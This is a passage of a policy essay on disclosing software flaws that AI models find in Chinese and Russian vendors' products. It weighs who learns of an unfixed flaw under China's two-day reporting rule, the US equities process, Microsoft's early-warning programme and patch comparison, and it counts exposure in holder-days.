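The formula also doesn't cover what the Tenda-like vendor would do with its own AI model. A company that ignores nine reported flaws might ignore 50 that it found itself, and it probably wouldn't pay for a scan in the first place. Neither giving the vendor a model nor notifying it of flaws is likely to get its customers a fix. Publishing the flaws would at least let customers protect themselves or replace the router.

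## Who else learns of an unfixed flaw

Anyone who reads a report about an unfixed flaw learns how to attack the product as well as how to repair it. By the time a fix reaches users, the AI developer, a triage firm, a coordinator, the vendor and at least one government may all know about the flaw. The table follows a flaw that an American developer finds from outside in a Chinese company's router.

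| Holder | What it learns | When | How a leak could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Everything, including failed attempts | First | Hackers, a dishonest employee or a court order |
| Triage firm | The flaw and how to trigger it | When it starts its review | The same, probably with less money for security |
| Coordinator | The full report, unless the finder encrypts it for the vendor | When the finder needs help reaching the vendor | A break-in, or a demand from its own government |
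| Vendor | The full report | On delivery | Staff, contractors or companies that share the code |
| Vendor's government | In China, at least the product, version and nature of the flaw | Within two days of the vendor | Its own spies may use the flaw |
| Everyone | The fix and whatever the finder publishes | When the fix comes out or the deadline passes | Already public |

It can be hard to tell who leaked a flaw, or whether anyone did. In August 2026, researchers at a Californian security company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. They told PHP's developers privately, but attempts to exploit the flaw began before the fix was public, according to InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a summary of a ChinaTalk essay. Someone may have leaked the report, found the same flaw independently, or noticed the repair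 in PHP's public code.

The finder's own records of unfixed flaws are also a target for attackers. If Anthropic scanned Chinese and Russian products on the scale of its open-source work, an American company would know of many unfixed flaws in them. Hikvision would have good reason to dislike that, even if Anthropic meant to help.

### China's two-day rule

In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued rules on flaws in "network products", which include hardware and software. A company that provides such a product must report any flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules took effect that September and were still in force in 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide.

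Mok (2021) explains in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* that the provider's duties begin when it discovers a flaw or when someone informs it of one. A Chinese router maker therefore has the same duty whether its own engineers found the flaw with an AI model or Anthropic told them about it. On paper, notification gives the Chinese government only what it would have received anyway.

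In practice, notifying vendors may tell the Chinese government about slightly more flaws than sharing AI tools would. A company that fails to report a flaw faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), but only if it refuses to correct its conduct or causes serious harm, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). A vendor that found 200 flaws in its own code might quietly repair some without reporting them. It would have more trouble hiding a flaw that a foreign company plans to publish along with the date the vendor learned of it.

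According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, the vendor's report must name the product, model and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and scope. The list does not include a working exploit, but an expert may be able to write one from a good technical description. The ministry then passes the information to CNCERT/CC and to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

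The rules also affect foreign companies. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found that a few foreign firms were reporting flaws in their own industrial control products to the ministry's database. One of them said it was not getting reports in return of flaws that others had found in its products. A finder who tells a European company about a flaw may therefore be informing Beijing too, if that company does business in China.

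Model access differs from notification mainly in what it could reveal about other companies' products. According to Duan and Xie's summary, the rules encourage but do not require outsiders to report flaws in a company's products. But in December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had not promptly told it about a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component used worldwide. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Cary and Del Rosso take the suspension to mean that finders must also report flaws in other companies' code.

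A Chinese vendor with Mythos could find flaws in Cisco's or Microsoft's products and come under pressure to report those flaws to the ministry. If Anthropic scans the vendor's router instead, the ministry learns only about flaws in the router and in any components it shares with other products. Anthropic can tell the maintainers of those components first.

Another clause bars people who look for flaws from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's own maker, which makes cooperation difficult in the other direction. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in a Cisco router can tell Cisco, but not JPCERT/CC or Anthropic.

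### What Chinese state security can see

CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database and shares the contents with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners included the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a contractor to the Chinese military. They concluded that reports filed with the industry ministry can reach both. Their evidence, drawn from regulations and membership lists, shows that a channel exists but not which reports went through it or what anyone did with them.

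Better evidence of misuse comes from a different database, which the Ministry of State Security oversees directly. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found signs that the ministry was delaying publication of serious flaws while its hackers used them. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* notes that the company later found the ministry had altered some of the older records. This happened before the two-day rule existed and involved flaws that people had submitted voluntarily.

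Private companies that support this second database have annual quotas. A top-tier company must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all 151 companies and got 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. The total assumes that every company meets its quota, and nobody outside the ministry has counted the submissions. A company with a model like Mythos could probably fill its annual quota in a few days, which is a strong reason not to give these companies such a model.

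Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest but do not prove that China's Ministry of Public Security receives zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. In one chat, employees discussed asking the ministry for zero-days from the contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

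Official and expert opinion is firmer than this evidence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2022 report to Congress, *China's Cyber Capabilities*, asserts that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* says only that it is reasonable to assume the ministry has access to some of the databases. Microsoft thought in 2022 that the two-day rule had "likely" increased Chinese hackers' use of zero-days, but it had less than a year of data.

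State security can therefore probably read many of the reports vendors file, and a finder should plan on that basis. But no attack appears to have been publicly traced to a flaw that a foreigner reported to a Chinese vendor. Beijing also needs such reports less than it needs flaws in American products, because it can pressure a Chinese vendor directly.

The system may also do some good. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Chinese security companies could use early reports to detect attacks before a fix exists, though they couldn't confirm that these companies see the reports. They also found signs that the system works badly. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022.

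### Russia's unfinished rules

Russia had no general equivalent of the two-day rule at the end of 2025. A defence ministry agency called FSTEC runs the national vulnerability database, and operators of critical infrastructure have to report attacks to a centre run by the FSB, the domestic security service. Neither arrangement requires programmers such as Igor Pavlov, who develops 7-Zip, to report every flaw in their software.

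This may change. In July 2025 the Duma, the lower house of parliament, rejected a bill to legalize independent security testing. Later that year lawmakers were discussing a replacement that would require researchers to report flaws to the security services, as in China. Anyone planning to report flaws to a Russian vendor would need to check whether it has since passed. The FSB can also pressure a Russian company without such a law, so its absence is only mildly reassuring.

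### What Washington can learn or keep back

American agencies also keep some flaws secret so that they can spy with them. They decide which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, it submits the flaw to a board drawn from intelligence, defence and civilian departments. The board weighs how useful the flaw is for spying against how many people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. Every year, it is supposed to review the flaws it has kept secret.

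The process "generally favors disclosure", according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. It did not say how many it was still withholding, so outsiders can't check whether the process generally favors disclosure.

In the best-known failure, which predates the charter, the National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for more than five years, until someone stole its attack code. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the code in April, and in May North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers.

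The equities process binds government agencies, not private finders. Anthropic can report a flaw to Hikvision without asking the board, and no American law appears to let an agency forbid this just because it wants to use the flaw. The government could still learn of a finding or delay its disclosure in other ways, such as seeking a court order or intercepting an unencrypted report on its way to Hikvision in Hangzhou.

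If export rules require a finder to get a licence before sending a patch to a company on the Entity List, the finder's application alerts the Commerce Department to the flaw. Commerce usually consults other departments, including Defense, before it decides, so any of them could learn of the flaw before the vendor does. A slow decision would also delay the patch.

Anthropic has also made it easier for its Project Glasswing partners to tell the government what they find. At first, partners had to keep findings inside the programme. Some had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive flaws or becoming targets, according to Quartz. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms so that partners may share findings, tools and code with outsiders if they follow responsible disclosure practices. These outsiders include other companies' security teams, open-source maintainers, journalists and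 government agencies, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

The change was sensible for American defenders. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had argued that no contract should stop a company from warning others about urgent risks, and small organisations outside Glasswing needed the information. The terms permit sharing but don't require it. Still, a Chinese vendor would notice that an American partner that finds a flaw in a Chinese router is now allowed to tell a government agency. Responsible disclosure normally means telling the vendor too, though the vendor can't confirm that it heard first.

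The vendor also cannot tell whether Anthropic has reported every flaw it found. If Anthropic reports 20 minor flaws in a router, the maker may wonder whether the company also found a more dangerous one and left it for American spies. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but the suspicion is reasonable because the American government gains nothing from telling a rival's company about a flaw that it could use.

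The US government may not need Anthropic's findings to learn of a flaw. The Pentagon confirmed in May that it was using Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems, and the same model could look for flaws in a Chinese router. A report from Anthropic would then help the vendor fix a flaw that American spies might otherwise have found on their own. This should make the vendor more eager to receive reports, but it also gives American agencies a reason to want fewer of them sent.

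### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes. The companies, several of which have been Chinese, use these details to prepare their products to block attacks.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft told programme members about the flaws in the two weeks before it released a fix on 8 July. Microsoft said attackers were trying to exploit SharePoint by 7 July. The fix was incomplete, and attackers soon got around it. They broke into about 400 organisations, including the American agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state.

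The timing raised suspicion that a member of the programme had leaked the details, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed a leak or named a culprit. The attackers might have found the flaws themselves or learned of them another way. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain SharePoint, which suggests another possible route but doesn't show that anyone used it.

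Even so, Microsoft confirmed in August 2025 that members in countries where companies must report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft had a stronger case in 2012, when it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

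The lesson for outside scanning is limited, because Microsoft was telling Chinese companies about flaws in American software. A Chinese router maker has to know about a flaw in its own router before it can write a patch, so the description can't be held back until the patch is released.

### When the fix gives the flaw away

Attackers can use a released fix to find the flaw it repairs. In patch comparison, an attacker compares a program before and after the fix and studies the few parts that changed. If the new version of a router's login page checks the length of a password and the old one didn't, the attacker can guess that a very long password will break into routers that still run the old version. Keeping the source code private doesn't prevent this, because AI models can compare the finished programs.

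Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, examined how often this leads to attacks. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group thought attackers might be using AI to turn patches and public notices into working attacks, but it did not claim to have measured how often they did so.

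Exploited zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Attacks on flaws that were already public grew faster, from under three a month to more than six. Secrecy before the fix still matters because most of the exploited flaws were zero-days, about 88 of the 141 based on these averages.

Attackers exploit few flaws overall. Google saw attacks on one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found a higher rate for flaws that AI had helped to find, 14 out of 1,061 (1.3%), but that this was about the same as VulnCheck's rate for all flaws. Attackers had used one of the 126 Glasswing findings that had public CVE records by then.

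These averages are less reassuring for serious flaws. In the first eight months of 2026, attackers used 75 of the flaws that Google rates high risk, up from 28 in all of 2025. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run their own code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. An AI agent found one such flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

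Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit disclosed flaws differ widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median time to exploitation for the first half of the year was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The gap probably comes from what each company counts, since VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers began to exploit long after publication. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200 per half-year, even as the number of published flaws rose sharply.

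Owners would have to install updates within days to be sure of beating the fastest attackers, and few do. A week after the PHP flaw became public, owners had patched more than a quarter of the vulnerable services in the United States but only 4% of those in China, according to InternetUA's summary of data from the internet-scanning company Censys. Chinese users are therefore among those most at risk when a fix for Chinese software comes out.

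Router owners are in a similar position. Google found that a handful of vendors, including the router brand Totolink, accounted for many of the year's published flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google*). About 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. If a cheap router doesn't update itself, the dangerous period may begin when the vendor releases the fix and last until the owner throws the router away.

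### Counting holders and days

Exposure can be measured in holder-days, the number of parties that know of a flaw multiplied by the days until users are protected. If four parties know of a flaw for 60 days, the exposure is 240 holder-days. If they learn of it at different times, the exposure is the sum of the days each party knows of it before users are protected.

The count below stops on the day the fix is released. After that, anyone can work out the flaw, and the remaining danger depends on how fast owners install the fix, which is the same for all three routes.

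Suppose a Chinese router maker learns of a flaw and takes 60 days to repair it. The maker reports the flaw to the industry ministry after two days, and the ministry immediately tells the police ministry's centre and CNCERT/CC. Under model access, the American developer keeps records of the vendor's session for 30 days, while a hosted scanning service keeps the finding until the vendor fixes the flaw.

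Under outside scanning, the developer finds the flaw on day 0, a triage firm receives it on day 20, and the vendor and a coordinator get the report on day 30. The vendor releases its fix on day 90.

| Holder | Model access | Hosted scanning | Outside scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Triage firm | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Coordinator | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Vendor | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Three Chinese state bodies | 174 | 174 | 174 |
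| **Holder-days** | **264** | **294** | **454** |

The Chinese state's share is 3 × 58 = 174 in every column, because its clock starts when the vendor learns of the flaw. All the extra exposure from outside scanning is on the finder's side. The finder can remove much of it. If the triage firm deletes its copy when it finishes on day 30, and the finder encrypts the report so that the coordinator can't read it, the total falls by 120 to 334. (The firm's staff will still remember something, but probably not enough to rebuild an attack.)

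The vendor's repair time matters more than any of this. Each extra day before the triage firm gets the flaw adds one holder-day, while each extra day of repair adds seven. If the vendor fixed the flaw in 10 days, the original 454 holder-days would fall to 104. Finders can therefore limit exposure by checking a flaw thoroughly before they report it and sending everything that would help the vendor repair it quickly.

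Model access scores best in the table only because the vendor in the example checks just its own router. Suppose the vendor also finds a flaw in an American company's router, tells the ministry, and never tells the American company. After a year the vendor and the three state bodies have accumulated 365 + 3 × 363 = 1,454 holder-days, and nobody is working on a fix. One such flaw adds more holder-days than model access saves on seven flaws in the vendor's own products, at 190 each.

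The measure counts every holder equally, even though a triage firm that wants the flaw fixed is much less dangerous than an intelligence agency that wants to use it. It also leaves out CNCERT/CC's partners, whose access outsiders cannot confirm, and anyone who has found the flaw independently. If no friendly finder looks for the flaw, the count is zero even though the router is no safer.

### Ways to reveal less

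Anthropic already uses hash commitments. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and each starts as only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and names the project and type of flaw when the disclosure period closes.

The ledger does little to ease the fear of selective reporting. It lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so a flaw it meant to withhold would never appear. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it published the hash. Outsiders can be sure of a date only if they saved a copy of the ledger.

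If a finder committed to the complete results of each scan as soon as it ended, an independent auditor could later check that every confirmed flaw went to the vendor. However, the auditor would have to see the results, so one more party would hold them. The auditor would also need to confirm that nobody had run a second scan in secret.

A finder can limit what a government gets from the vendor by sending a minimal report, which describes the flaw and includes a file that crashes the program but leaves out a finished attack. The Chinese ministry's list of required contents doesn't include an attack either, so the vendor would have less to pass on. Microsoft did something similar for Chinese members of its programme. But AI models can now turn a good description into an attack fairly quickly, so leaving out the attack gains less time than it once did. If the finder also cut the description,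 engineers would take longer to repair the flaw, and the table shows how much that delay matters.

Sending the details in stages works best before the vendor has replied. The finder could first say that it has found a serious flaw in a named router and ask for an encryption key, then send the details once the security team answers. If the vendor never replied, as happened with Tenda, neither it nor anyone else reading its mail would receive the details. The first message might start China's two-day reporting period, but the vendor would have almost nothing to report yet.

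Staging disclosure is less useful once a patch is out. Anthropic's current policy is to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which should slow down unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers can compare the patched software with the old version on the first day to look for the flaw. A vendor can protect its customers better by installing updates automatically, or at least by releasing them for every affected model on the same day, since a fix for one model reveals the flaw in the others.

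Cryptographers have a more ambitious idea, the zero-knowledge proof, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "I know an input that makes this program fail in a dangerous way". The finder runs the program on the secret input and produces a proof that the run followed the program's rules and ended in that failure. Anyone can check the proof without learning the input. In 2023 a system called Cheesecloth produced such proofs for known flaws in old versions of FFmpeg and OpenSSL.

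A neutral coordinator that carries encrypted reports could use such a proof to confirm that a disputed flaw was real without reading the report, and then press the vendor to act. Publishing a proof might also help when a vendor ignores a flaw. Customers would know that the danger was real, and attackers would get no instructions, though they would learn which product to search.

These proofs are still hard to produce for closed devices, because the finder has to describe the whole run mathematically, including how the router's processor and hardware behave. The person checking the proof also has to be able to obtain the program. The vendor still needs the secret input, or something close to it, to find and fix the mistake, and once it has that, the two-day rule applies as before.
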